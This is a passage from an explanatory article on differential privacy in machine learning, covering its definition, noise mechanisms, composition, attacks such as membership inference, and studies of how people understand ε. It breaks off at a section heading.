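# Why differential privacy is hard to reason about, and how one training record can change a large model

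## What does it mean for a trained model to keep its data private?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record in a dataset can affect an algorithm's output. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith presented it in 2006 as a way to release statistics about a group without exposing any individual in it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that quantifies the risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers by Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018), reports that the US Census Bureau, Google, Apple and Uber had already used it.

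Researchers also apply the definition to machine learning, where the algorithm is a training procedure and its output is a model. Developers train models on emails, chats and patient files, and the models can reproduce some of that material. Differential privacy can provably limit this, but it is hard to reason about. It does not match what most people mean by privacy, and it limits the influence of one record among millions, which intuitively seems to be zero already.

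### How a dataset becomes a model

A record is one item of training data, such as an image, a document, a row in a table or a patient's file. A model is a formula containing many numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts.

It does so by repetition. The training software draws a small group of records, called a batch, and runs the current model on each. A loss function turns each result into one number, the loss, which is high when the model did badly. A language model does badly when it gives a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The software then computes the gradient of the loss, which is a list with one entry per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. It averages the gradients over the batch and moves every weight a small step the other way, so that the loss on those records tends to fall. With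 weights $\theta$, batch $B$, step size $\eta$ and loss $L$, one step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x)$$

Each time a record appears in a batch, it affects the model directly through its own term in the batch's gradient sum. It also affects every later step indirectly, because those steps start from weights that the record helped change.

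Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained small language models with 124 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. They split the text into about 2.4 million rows and trained for 9,536 steps, using 256 rows in each. Each row was used in only one step, alongside 255 others.

Training also involves chance, because it starts from random weights and processes the records in random order. The computer generates both from a starting number, the random seed. With the same seed, the same data and carefully controlled software, a run is repeatable to the last bit. Speck and Shepard checked this by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights from two machines after 199 steps. With another seed, the same dataset produces a different model. So it is best to think of training as a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces one of many possible models, some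 more probable than others.

Developers want this procedure to produce a model that generalises, meaning that it does well on records it never saw. They check this by scoring the model on a held-out set of records, a step called validation. *TRAP* (2026), a study of memorisation in language models, warns against taking a good validation score as a sign that the model has absorbed only general patterns. On one of its test collections, a set of essays, memorisation rose throughout training, even before validation results reached their best.

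### Four everyday ideas of privacy

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the files of a million patients, one record per patient, so that a doctor can type in a few facts and get likely diagnoses. Alice, one of these patients, is 36, smokes, and has high blood pressure and a bad knee. She also had tuberculosis some years ago, which she wants only the hospital to know. What privacy guarantee should she ask for?

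She might ask that the model never repeat her text. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, imagines a writer, Paul, who applies a similar test. He types in the first half of his article, gets the second half back word for word, and concludes that the developer trained on it. Verbatim output can do harm. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Differentially Private Machine Learning*, show a model that outputs a credit card number found in only one person's data. They also show a model that outputs "Please let me know if you have any questions", which exposes nothing because everyone writes it. Much of what models repeat is similarly harmless. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) re-examined strings that earlier work had counted as memorised by a model with a billion weights, and found licence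 agreements, book passages, code snippets and predictable patterns, but no sensitive personal identifiers.

A ban on repetition also fails to prevent some leaks. Alice's case follows an example in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025), which studies models trained on sequences of medical codes. A useful model should infer tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain merely because one such patient in the training data had it. The second inference would reveal Alice's tuberculosis to anyone who knew her age and complaints, even if the model never copied a line of her file.

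Alice might instead ask the hospital to remove her name. In the late 1990s, the Massachusetts agency that insured state employees removed names, addresses and Social Security numbers from records of their hospital visits before giving the records to researchers. According to Nissim and colleagues, Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the public voter roll for a small fee and looked up the governor, William Weld. Exactly one medical record matched his gender, ZIP code and date of birth, and she mailed it to him.

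Privacy is even harder to protect in free text. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman who tells a friend by text message that she is getting divorced. Deleting every message she sent would not remove the news, because the friend's message to a third person also contains it. A reply asking who will have custody of the children reveals it too, though it contains neither a name nor the word "divorce".

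A patient also can't rely on the size of a dataset to hide her record. Nissim and colleagues show why with a hypothetical example. In March a professor publishes that a university's first-year class has 3,005 students, 202 of them from families earning over $350,000. In April a colleague, unaware of the first report, publishes that the class has 3,004 students, 201 of them from such families. A student who reads both reports and finds out who left in between can infer that the family of the student who left earns over $350,000, even though each report gave only totals for thousands of people. A large dataset also protects typical people better than unusual ones. Tonekaboni and colleagues separately examined patients whose diagnosis or procedure occurs only once in the training data, since they are the easiest to re-identify.

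The strictest privacy requirement is that nobody should be able to learn anything about Alice from the model. No useful model can meet this requirement. If the hospital's data show that smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer, a colleague who knows that Alice smokes learns something about her health. He would have learned it even if she had never been a patient there. Shmatikov makes the same point with a smoker whose insurance premiums go up after a study that didn't include the smoker. The smoker may also decide to quit, and the study was done to discover such facts.

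These requests lead to different verdicts on the same model:

| Output of the hospital model | "It never repeats my text" | "My name is gone" | "I am lost in the crowd" | "Nobody can learn anything about me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stock phrase found in Alice's file and thousands of others | broken | kept | kept | kept |
| Tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain, because of Alice's file | kept | kept | kept | broken |
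| A raised risk of lung cancer for smokers | kept | kept | kept | broken |

The two middle columns never change. They record whether the files carry names and how many files there are, which are both settled before training begins, so they cannot distinguish a leaky model from a safe one. The last column does depend on what the model outputs, but it puts the tuberculosis leak and the smoking statistic in the same category, and most people would want to separate them.

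### The counterfactual question

The two differ in whether they depend on Alice's record. If we remove her record and retrain the model, the link between smoking and cancer remains, but the odd guess about tuberculosis disappears. Nissim and colleagues use the term "opt-out scenario" for an analysis that uses everyone's data except one person's. Anything an outsider could still work out about Alice in her opt-out scenario did not come from her record.

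The question is about the procedure that produced an output, rather than the output itself. In another of the primer's examples, a school employee wants to publish a representative grade average for the ninth grade. The figure 3.5 seems harmless, but if she got it by taking the first student in the alphabet, she has published that student's grades. If she instead combines the most common first name, the most common surname and the average grade, she might announce that "John Smith" has a 3.1. The following week, a real John Smith joins the class. The statement looks far more intrusive than a bare 3.5, but it reveals nothing private about him because his record wasn't used to produce it.

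A large model's output alone rarely shows whether the model memorized a patient's record or inferred a diagnosis from general patterns. Tonekaboni and colleagues found that their test model often predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. They attributed this to sound medical inference, because low counts are common in people with HIV. The same model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old when given little more than a history of falls, and they flagged that case for further checks. The direct way to check is to train a second model without the patient's record. Their follow-up test instead changes personal details in the prompt, such as age, and looks for a sudden shift in the prediction. This avoids training a second model, but the evidence is indirect because a diagnosis can depend on age for good medical reasons.

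Randomness complicates even that comparison, because two models trained with different seeds, one with Alice's file and one without, will also differ for reasons unrelated to Alice. One remedy is to use the same seed for both. Speck and Shepard did this with pairs of training runs that were identical until they swapped one row in one batch. The other remedy is to average over the randomness. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained many models on random subsets of a dataset. For each document, they compared the average accuracy of models that had trained on it with that of models that had not, and called the gap counterfactual memorisation. The gap is small for a stock phrase, because models can still learn it from other copies, and large for a passage that a model can predict only after training on it.

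Differential privacy builds on the same comparison but is stricter, requiring training to produce nearly the same range of models with nearly the same probabilities, with or without any one record. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) interprets this as a limit on the causal effect of one data point, meaning how much changing it can alter the result while the other data points stay fixed. The comparison does not cover the information about a person that other people's records contain. In the paper's example, a mother and son both join a survey about a genetic disease. The mother's answer may have almost no effect on the published result, but the son's answer will still carry information about her.

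### Two attacks and two intuitions

Researchers test whether a model leaks by attacking it. In one such attack, membership inference, the attacker uses the trained model to decide whether a given record was in its training data. This can be damaging in itself. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on tuberculosis patients' records, confirming that Alice's record was among them would reveal her diagnosis.

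Training-data extraction means recovering the contents of training records by querying the model. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) gives the example of a prompt such as "Their email address is...", where the model's most probable continuation is a real person's address.

Membership inference is closely tied to the counterfactual question because the attacker has to distinguish a model trained with the record from one trained without it. If training would have produced the same models either way, no attacker can do better than guessing.

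Two intuitions suggest that Alice has little to fear. The first, that a single record among millions cannot matter, holds for simple statistics but not necessarily for trained models. Removing one patient from a million changes the average age by less than an hour, however old the patient was. In Speck and Shepard's runs, a row of text supplied one of 256 terms in one of 9,536 steps, which seems just as harmless. But a model holds millions of separate numbers, and training does not necessarily limit a record's effect on them as averaging would.

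A small effect can reveal a lot, contrary to the other intuition. When one student left, the published count fell from 202 to 201, a change of half a per cent, and that was enough to disclose a family's income. Those counts were exact, but training varies with the random seed, so an outsider could learn from any slight shift that Alice's file causes in the weights only if it stood out against that variation.

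## What exactly does differential privacy promise?

Exact averages can leak in the same way as the exact student counts. Suppose a firm announces that its 1,000 employees earn 50,000 a year on average. One of them leaves, and the firm announces that the remaining 999 earn 49,950 on average. The average has fallen by only 0.1 per cent, but the total payroll has fallen from 1,000 × 50,000 = 50,000,000 to 999 × 49,950 = 49,900,050, so the person who left earned 99,950.

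Rounding the averages does not reliably prevent this. If the firm rounds to the nearest thousand, both of its averages become 50,000 and the leak disappears. But an average of 49,500 rounds up to 50,000 while 49,499 rounds down to 49,000, and a change of 1,000 in one employee's salary can move the average from one to the other. Someone who already knew the other 999 salaries could tell the two cases apart.

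Every method without randomness has this flaw unless it ignores the data. Replacing one record at a time turns any dataset of 1,000 people into any other in at most 1,000 steps. If no single replacement ever changed the output, the output would be the same for every dataset. A useful method must therefore change its output at some step, and at that step an outsider who knows the other records learns something about the one that changed. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis by Damien Desfontaines, uses this argument against a goal that the statistician Tore Dalenius set in 1977, under which a published statistic should not help anyone determine a single record more accurately. Adding randomness does not make that goal achievable for a useful method, because if no replacement changed the probabilities of the outputs, those probabilities would be the same for every dataset.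 Randomness does allow a compromise, in which each replacement shifts the probabilities slightly and the shifts add up across many records.

### The definition

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, made this compromise precise in 2006 under the name "ε-indistinguishability". In the form that researchers now use most, a randomised algorithm $M$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and all sets $S$ of possible outputs,

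$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here $M(D)$ is the output of one run on dataset $D$, such as a published average or a trained model. $S$ can be any collection of outputs, such as all averages above 50,000 or all models that predict tuberculosis for a patient like Alice. The probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices, with the dataset held fixed, so the definition involves no assumption about how typical the data are.

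When δ = 0, which is called pure differential privacy, one record can make an output at most $e^ε$ times as probable, where $e$ is about 2.718. This factor is 1.105 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 2,981 at ε = 8. Because the definition also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, the record cannot make any output less probable by more than the same factor. Vadhan (2017) explains in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* that the exponential is convenient because the ε values add when two such factors are multiplied.

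The inequality has to hold for every possible pair of neighbouring datasets, including very implausible ones, as Charest and Drechsler (2026) point out in *Differential Privacy and its Application to Survey Data*. The hospital therefore cannot establish the guarantee by comparing its real files with a copy that lacks Alice's. Because the guarantee covers every pair, it also holds against an attacker who knows every record except Alice's, or who chose all the others.

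Because the guarantee must hold for all sets of outputs, it rules out algorithms that are safe only for most people on most runs. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues consider an algorithm that picks a person at random and publishes that person's record. With 1,000 people, changing Alice's record makes a difference in only one run in 1,000, so the algorithm would seem nearly harmless if judged by the average change, even though every run exposes somebody. Pure differential privacy forbids this algorithm at any ε, because the output "Alice's record" has probability 1/1,000 when she is in the data and zero when someone else replaces her. The definition allows the first probability to be at most e^ε times the second, which is still zero.

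*Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) added δ to cover noise from the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Far out in its tails, the ratio between the probabilities of two nearby values grows without limit, so no ε bounds it for every output. δ allows for these very rare outputs.

How bad such a rare event can be depends on the algorithm. Cynthia Dwork's 2022 survey, *Differential privacy: getting more for less*, describes an algorithm that publishes the entire dataset with probability one in a million and otherwise publishes nothing. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001. Adding Gaussian noise also satisfies the definition with a positive δ, but never produces an output that rules out one of the two datasets. Because ε and δ don't distinguish these cases, δ has to be very small. A δ of 1/1,000 would permit an algorithm that publishes one of 1,000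 records at random.

The two numbers also depend on what "differ in one record" means. Some authors call two datasets neighbours if adding or removing one record turns one into the other, and others if replacing one record does. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an algorithm with ε = 1 for additions and removals is only guaranteed to have ε = 2 for replacements.

### How much noise an average needs

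To make an average private, the firm can add random noise to it. How much it needs depends on the sensitivity, the largest change in the result that altering one record can cause. For a function $f$ that returns a number,

$$\Delta f = \max_{D, D'} |f(D) - f(D')|$$

where the maximum runs over all neighbouring datasets. Sensitivity is a property of the function, so the firm can calculate it before seeing a single salary. For a count of employees with some trait it is 1. For an average it is infinite unless salaries have a limit, because one sufficiently large salary could move the average by any amount.

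Suppose the firm counts any salary above 200,000 as 200,000, and everyone knows it has 1,000 employees. Replacing one record can change the total by at most 200,000, and so the average by at most 200,000 / 1,000 = 200. The sensitivity is therefore 200, even though replacing someone on 50,000 with someone on 60,000 would change the average by only 10. The firm should not set the limit by looking up its highest salary, because the limit would then reveal information about one person.

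Dwork, McSherry and colleagues drew the noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its density at a value $z$ is

$$\frac{1}{2b}\, e^{-|z|/b}$$

where the scale $b$ is the average size of the noise. Their method, now called the Laplace mechanism, sets the scale to the sensitivity divided by ε. For the firm at ε = 1 that is 200 / 1 = 200.

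The proof takes one line. Consider any published value $t$. To produce it from dataset $D$, the noise must equal $t - f(D)$, and from $D'$ it must equal $t - f(D')$. These two amounts of noise differ by at most Δf, and over that distance the Laplace density changes by a factor of at most

$$e^{\Delta f / b} = e^{\varepsilon}$$

With a noise scale of 200, the published average lands within 600 of the true one about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for most uses of an average near 50,000. The noise also prevents an outsider from working out a salary by subtraction. Suppose the employee who earns 99,950 leaves and a successor whose salary is public takes the job. To estimate the departed employee's salary, an outsider must subtract one noisy average from the other and multiply by 1,000, which also multiplies the noise. The estimate has a standard deviation of 400,000, twice the highest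 salary that the firm counts.

Sensitivity can be small even when the output is long. If the firm publishes how many people fall into each salary band, replacing one record takes one person out of a band and puts another into a band. The changes add up to at most 2, whether there are ten bands or ten thousand. There is no such natural limit on how much one record can change a trained model's weights, so DP-SGD, the usual method for private training, limits the size of each record's gradient.

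A mistake about sensitivity weakens the guarantee without making the output look wrong. In an example from Desfontaines's thesis, a company wants to publish how many suggestions it has received from customers, each of whom may send up to five. If it adds noise of scale 1, as it would for a count of people at ε = 1, the guarantee for a customer who sent five suggestions weakens to ε = 5. To guarantee ε = 1 for every customer, the company needs to treat everything from one customer as one record and add noise of scale 5.

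### Coin flips instead of a trusted curator

The Laplace mechanism requires someone to hold the true data, unlike randomised response, a survey technique from 1965. Desfontaines's blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* gives the example of a survey about whether participants used illegal drugs in the past week. Each participant secretly flips a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

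A drug user therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 75%. Someone who took no drugs still says it with probability 25% because of the coin, so a "yes" doesn't prove drug use. The probabilities are reversed for "no". Either answer is three times as probable from one group as from the other, so $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$ and ε = ln 3, about 1.1.

The researcher can still estimate the total. If 400 of 1,000 people say "yes", about 500 of the answers were random, and about 250 of those were "yes". So about 150 of the 500 truthful answers were "yes", or 30%. The guarantee depends on the coin's bias. If participants answer truthfully only a quarter of the time and randomly otherwise, ε falls to about 0.5. If they answer truthfully three quarters of the time, it rises to about 1.9.

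Doing without a trusted curator makes the result less accurate. With 1,000 participants, the coin flips alone give the estimated number of drug users a standard deviation of about 27 people. If a curator collected truthful answers and added Laplace noise at the same ε, the standard deviation would be about 1.3. Companies have accepted this loss, and according to Dwork's survey, randomised response accounts for most industrial use of differential privacy. With randomised response, a company's servers never hold the true answers, so a break-in cannot reveal them.

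### ε as a limit on belief

An ε of 1.1 means little by itself, but Bayes' rule turns it into a limit on what an attacker can come to believe. Suppose an insurer wonders whether Alice's record was in a training set of tuberculosis patients, and already knows every other record. Then only two datasets are possible, $D_{\text{in}}$ with her record and $D_{\text{out}}$ without it. When the insurer sees an output $y$, the rule gives

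$$\frac{\Pr[D_{\text{in}} \mid y]}{\Pr[D_{\text{out}} \mid y]} = \frac{\Pr[D_{\text{in}}]}{\Pr[D_{\text{out}}]} \times \frac{\Pr[M(D_{\text{in}}) = y]}{\Pr[M(D_{\text{out}}) = y]}$$

The odds after seeing the output equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely that output is under one dataset than the other. *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* points out that this multiplier is exactly the ratio that pure differential privacy limits to $e^{\varepsilon}$.

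If the insurer starts with a 1% suspicion, the odds are 1 to 99. At ε = 1 they can rise to at most 2.7 to 99, which is a probability of about 2.7%. At ε = 8 they can rise to 2,981 to 99, or about 97%. With δ = 0, the highest possible beliefs are:

| Suspicion before | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 60% | 97% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 99.3% | 99.97% |

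The odds that an attacker's suspicion is right can also fall by the same factor, so at ε = ln 3 an attacker who starts at 50% ends between 25% and 75%. All these figures are limits, which an attacker reaches only if the algorithm uses its full privacy budget and happens to produce one of the most revealing outputs.

They also cover only what Alice's record contributes, so a general finding, such as the link between smoking and lung cancer, can raise the insurer's estimate of a smoker's risk beyond the limits in the table. Vadhan states the general version, which holds whatever the attacker already knows. After seeing the output, the attacker's beliefs about the data stay close to what they would have been if the same output had come from a run without her data.

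Kazan and Reiter (2023), in *Prior-itizing Privacy*, propose choosing ε by working backwards from an attacker's beliefs. The data holder decides how far it would let the attacker's suspicion rise from each starting point, then calculates the largest ε that meets all those limits. It might accept a tenfold rise from 0.1%, for instance, but not a rise from 40% to more than 48%. In one example, a healthcare provider wants to publish counts of COVID-19 patients. Kazan and Reiter calculate ε for three versions, which let suspicion grow by a factor of at most 1.5, 3 or 6, and get values of 0.51, 1.30 and 2.04. The published count equals the true count 25% of the time in the strictest version and 77% of the time in the loosest.

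Some organisations have chosen values of epsilon far above those first recommended. Kazan and Reiter cite early advice to use 0.01, 0.1 or at most about 1.1. They contrast this with later deployments that used 8.6 for OnTheMap, a US Census Bureau data tool, 14 for a version of Apple's iOS, and the equivalent of 17.14 for the 2020 census redistricting data. At 8.6, the general limit would allow a suspicion of 1% to rise to about 98%.

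*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help organisations assess such claims. NIST, the US standards agency, first drafted it in 2023. Its announcement of the final version gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that its software makes re-identification impossible. Differential privacy guarantees only a limit that depends on ε and δ, not that re-identification is impossible. Gary Howarth, a co-author of the guidelines, said there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

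### ε as a limit on an attacker's error rates

The limit on belief depends on the attacker's starting suspicion, which varies between attackers. Statisticians can avoid assuming a starting suspicion by treating membership inference as a hypothesis test, in which the attacker must declare Alice's record "in" or "out". The test has two error probabilities: α, the probability of saying "in" when her record was absent (a false positive), and β, the probability of saying "out" when it was present (a false negative).

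Any rule for deciding amounts to a set $S$ of outputs on which the attacker says "in". Putting that set into the definition gives

$$1 - \beta \le e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta$$

The left side is the chance of catching Alice when her record is there. Applying the definition to the outputs on which the attacker says "out" gives the same inequality with α and β exchanged:

$$1 - \alpha \le e^{\varepsilon}\beta + \delta$$

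Together they mean an attacker can't make both kinds of error rare. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate detects Alice's record at most 2.7% of the time. An attacker whose two error rates are equal makes each error at least 27% of the time.

At ε = 8 the limits are much looser. An attacker with a 1% false positive rate could detect her record more than 99.9% of the time, and one with a 0.01% false positive rate could detect it 30% of the time.

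Randomised response shows that an attacker can reach these limits. A researcher who labels everyone who says "yes" a drug user mislabels 25% of non-users and correctly labels 75% of users. The second rate is three times the first, and with ε = ln 3, no test with the same false positive rate can do better.

A single (ε, δ) pair is often a crude summary of the trade-off. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) presents an alternative called f-differential privacy, which specifies a whole curve giving the lowest false negative rate that any attacker could achieve at each false positive rate. The curve comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard statistical result that the best test ranks outputs by how much more probable they are under one hypothesis than under the other. An (ε, δ) guarantee corresponds to a curve made of straight lines. Gaussian noise has a smooth curve,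 and describing it with one ε and one δ loses some of that information.

### Reusing the output, the data and the people

Differential privacy survives any processing that does not use the original data again, a property called post-processing. If the firm's noisy average is 49,873, anyone can round it to 50,000, multiply it by 1,000 to estimate the payroll or compare it with a leaked tax file, and ε remains 1. This holds because every event in the processed result corresponds to a set of original outputs, and the definition already covers all such sets. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) describes a private algorithm as a channel from the data to the output. Post-processing happens at the receiving end, so it cannot extract more about Alice's record than the channel has already let through.

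If training satisfies ε = 1 and the hospital publishes the weights, the privacy guarantee is still ε = 1 after a million prompts. It also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Using the data again does weaken the privacy guarantee. Someone who answers the drug question twice with fresh coins will say "yes" both times with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% if they used drugs and 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% if they did not. The ratio of these probabilities is 9, up from 3 for a single answer, so ε doubles. In general, $k$ releases from the same data, each with parameters ε and δ, together satisfy differential privacy with parameters kε and kδ. This rule, basic composition, holds even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

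The firm's two noisy averages therefore have a combined ε of 2, which would let a suspicion of 1% rise to as much as 6.9%. If the firm publishes one average every month for a year at ε = 1 each, the total is 12, and the same suspicion could rise above 99.9%. To keep the year's total at 1, the firm must use ε = 1/12 each month, which raises the noise scale from 200 to 2,400. Researchers call the total a privacy budget because it has to be divided among the releases.

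Some accumulation of privacy loss is unavoidable. If the firm answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, an outsider could average the answers and cut the noise to a tenth. Different questions can be just as revealing. Vadhan cites Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim's result that an attacker with enough approximate statistics can reconstruct almost an entire dataset.

But adding up the ε values usually overstates the cost. If a participant in the drug survey says "yes" once and "no" once, the answers cancel, because users and non-users produce that pair equally often. Over many releases, some outputs count as evidence that Alice's record is present and others as evidence that it is absent. A result called advanced composition takes this into account. In the version that Dwork's survey gives, $k$ releases with pure guarantee ε together satisfy

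$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$$

where δ′ is a small probability, chosen by the analyst, that becomes the δ of the combined guarantee. For 10,000 releases at ε = 0.01 each, basic composition gives a total of 100, which is useless. Advanced composition with δ′ = 0.000001 gives about 6.3. Training a model can take tens of thousands of gradient steps, and Charest and Drechsler note that private training would be impractical without calculations of this kind.

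The guarantee also weakens when several records change together. If a family of four joins the hospital's dataset, adding them one at a time crosses four pairs of neighbouring datasets, and each step can multiply a probability by $e^{\varepsilon}$. So an ε of 1 for one record becomes 4 for the family, enough to let a 1% suspicion that all four are present, rather than none of them, rise to 36%. The added probability grows faster. Vadhan's bound for a group of $k$ is

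$$k \cdot e^{k\varepsilon} \cdot \delta$$

For this family, a δ of one in a million becomes about one in 5,000. For twelve people at the same settings, the bound exceeds 1, so it provides no guarantee.

Howarth's practical version of this advice is that protecting small groups may take more noise, because they tend to stand out. To give any four employees together the protection that one has at ε = 1, the firm would set ε to 1/4, which would raise the noise scale on its average salary from 200 to 800.

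The same calculation applies to one person with several records. If the hospital counts each visit as a record and Alice came four times, training at ε = 1 protects each visit at ε = 1 but her whole history only at ε = 4.

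## Why does that promise clash with everyday ideas of privacy?

Differential privacy limits only how much Alice's own record adds to what others can learn. If her insurer knows she smokes and learns from the hospital's data that smoking causes lung cancer, it can still raise her premium, just as it could if she had never been a patient. Many people would call that a loss of privacy, because they care what others know about them, wherever that knowledge came from.

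### Harm to people who never took part

The mismatch is worse when a developer builds a model to predict something private. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) compares two models trained on the same conversations: one predicts the next word, and the other predicts whether each speaker has a mental illness. The second model could satisfy differential privacy at a small ε and still diagnose strangers whose conversations were not in the training data. Cyffers calls adding differential privacy to a task like this "privacy-washing", because the developer wants to learn what the speakers want to hide.

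In 1977, Dalenius proposed a privacy goal that would have ruled out both harms. As Dwork's 2006 paper *Differential Privacy* describes it, access to a database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without that access. Dwork showed that an attacker can violate this goal using one outside fact, even if the victim is not in the database.

Suppose that the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio host, is a secret, and that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little on its own, but the attacker can look up the Lithuanian average in the database and subtract two inches to get her height.

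Adding noise doesn't prevent this. If the average covers 10,000 women and the publisher limits each height to between 48 and 84 inches, replacing one record moves the average by at most 36 / 10,000 = 0.0036 inches. At ε = 1, Laplace noise would typically shift the published figure by a few thousandths of an inch. The attacker still learns Gross's height, even though the guarantee for each Lithuanian woman is strong.

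Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, extend the example to nearly any useful release and any secret. A simplified version of their proof uses a secret with two possible values:

1. A useful release must tell people something they could not have predicted. Say the hospital will publish whether its average patient stays longer than five days, and the insurer thinks yes and no equally likely.
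2. An informant who has seen the data compares that answer with the answer to "Has Alice had tuberculosis?" and tells the insurer only whether the two match. This reveals nothing about Alice yet, since a match is equally likely whether or not she had the disease.
3. The hospital publishes its answer. The insurer now knows one of the two answers and whether they match, and so knows the other.

The full proof hides longer secrets in the same way. The informant turns the unpredictable part of the release into random bits and uses them as a key to encrypt the secret. When the release is noisy, techniques related to error correction let the attacker recover the same key from a slightly different version of the data.

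Dwork and Naor concede that this attacker is "arguably contrived", and few insurers have such an informant. Their result shows that no useful method can prevent every disclosure, but it doesn't show that disclosures of this kind are common. The smoking example, however, works without an informant, as long as the insurer knows that Alice smokes.

Encryption meets a goal much like Dalenius's. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message learns essentially nothing about its contents, while the recipient, who has the key, can read all of it. Dwork points out that a published statistic has no such key, so the researcher who should learn from it and the insurer who should not both read the same number. She therefore replaced the absolute goal with a relative one. Something bad may still come out about Alice, but taking part makes that at most slightly more likely.

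### What one output can show

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a result, so nobody can confirm it by looking at the result. If a firm publishes an average salary of 49,873, readers can't tell whether the figure is the exact average or the average plus noise. Running the procedure many times would reveal more, but a one-in-a-million failure could easily go unnoticed in thousands of runs.

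*What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested whether seeing sample outputs helps people understand the protection differential privacy offers. The study asked 963 US adults to imagine a workplace survey about whether their manager supports them. The respondent wants to answer "no", everyone else will answer "yes", and the manager may retaliate. The company adds Laplace noise to the number of "no" answers and sends the manager one report.

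Some respondents saw five possible reports for each choice they could make, with a warning that the counts could be fractional or negative. Others read the odds that a report would expose them, either as text alone or with a grid of icons. Each respondent in these groups saw figures for one of four values of ε. One control group read about a survey with no privacy protection, and another read a general description of differential privacy that left out ε.

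The odds come from a short calculation. The true count is 1 if the employee answers "no" and 0 otherwise, so the manager's best rule is to suspect the employee whenever the report shows more than 0.5. If the true count is 0, the noise pushes it past 0.5 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\varepsilon/2}$$

and if the true count is 1, the report stays above 0.5 with one minus that probability. Out of 100 possible reports, the number that would make the manager suspect a "no" is:

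| ε | Employee stays out or answers "yes" | Employee answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

Respondents then answered two true-or-false questions about their risk. Compared with people who saw sample reports, those who read the figures as text had 4.7 times the odds of a higher score, and those who also saw the icons had 7.6 times the odds. One person who had seen the sample reports asked for the chances that the manager would get a higher number, which the other groups had received.

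People understood the sample reports least but were most likely to share their data after seeing them. Their odds of sharing were almost four times those of people who read the description without ε, while the other two formats roughly doubled the odds. A company that judged its explanations by how many people agreed to take part would therefore choose the sample reports.

### Neither locked nor unlocked

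The table has no row where the employee goes from safe to exposed, but people often think of privacy as either one or the other. Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) found this in *Models Matter*, when they interviewed 24 US residents about a non-profit that collects medical records. The interviewees saw metaphors, diagrams or labels explaining differential privacy, and several compared it to encryption. One asked which type of encryption the non-profit used.

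A lock icon suits encrypted data, which are either readable or not. Differential privacy always reveals some information unless ε and δ are both zero, in which case the output cannot depend on the data at all. One interviewee pointed out that if a published report used some form of their information, "it's not completely locked". Smart and colleagues replaced the locks with arrows that show who can see the data.

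Older methods of protection also offer degrees of privacy, but this is less obvious because removing names seems to make a dataset anonymous in a single step. Even without names, ZIP code, birth date and sex together were enough to single out 87.1% of people in the 1990 US census, according to a finding by Sweeney that Cyffers cites. After Netflix released film ratings without names, researchers matched some users to their public profiles on another film site, and their chance of success depended on how many films a user had rated. Each extra detail makes a match more likely, and there is no single point at which the data stop being anonymous.

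Thinking of privacy in degrees requires reasoning about probabilities, which people find hard. Many judge a risk of 1 in 10 to be smaller than a risk of 10 in 100 because the numbers are smaller, so Nanayakkara and colleagues gave all their odds out of 100.

### The same ε for a coin and an emoji

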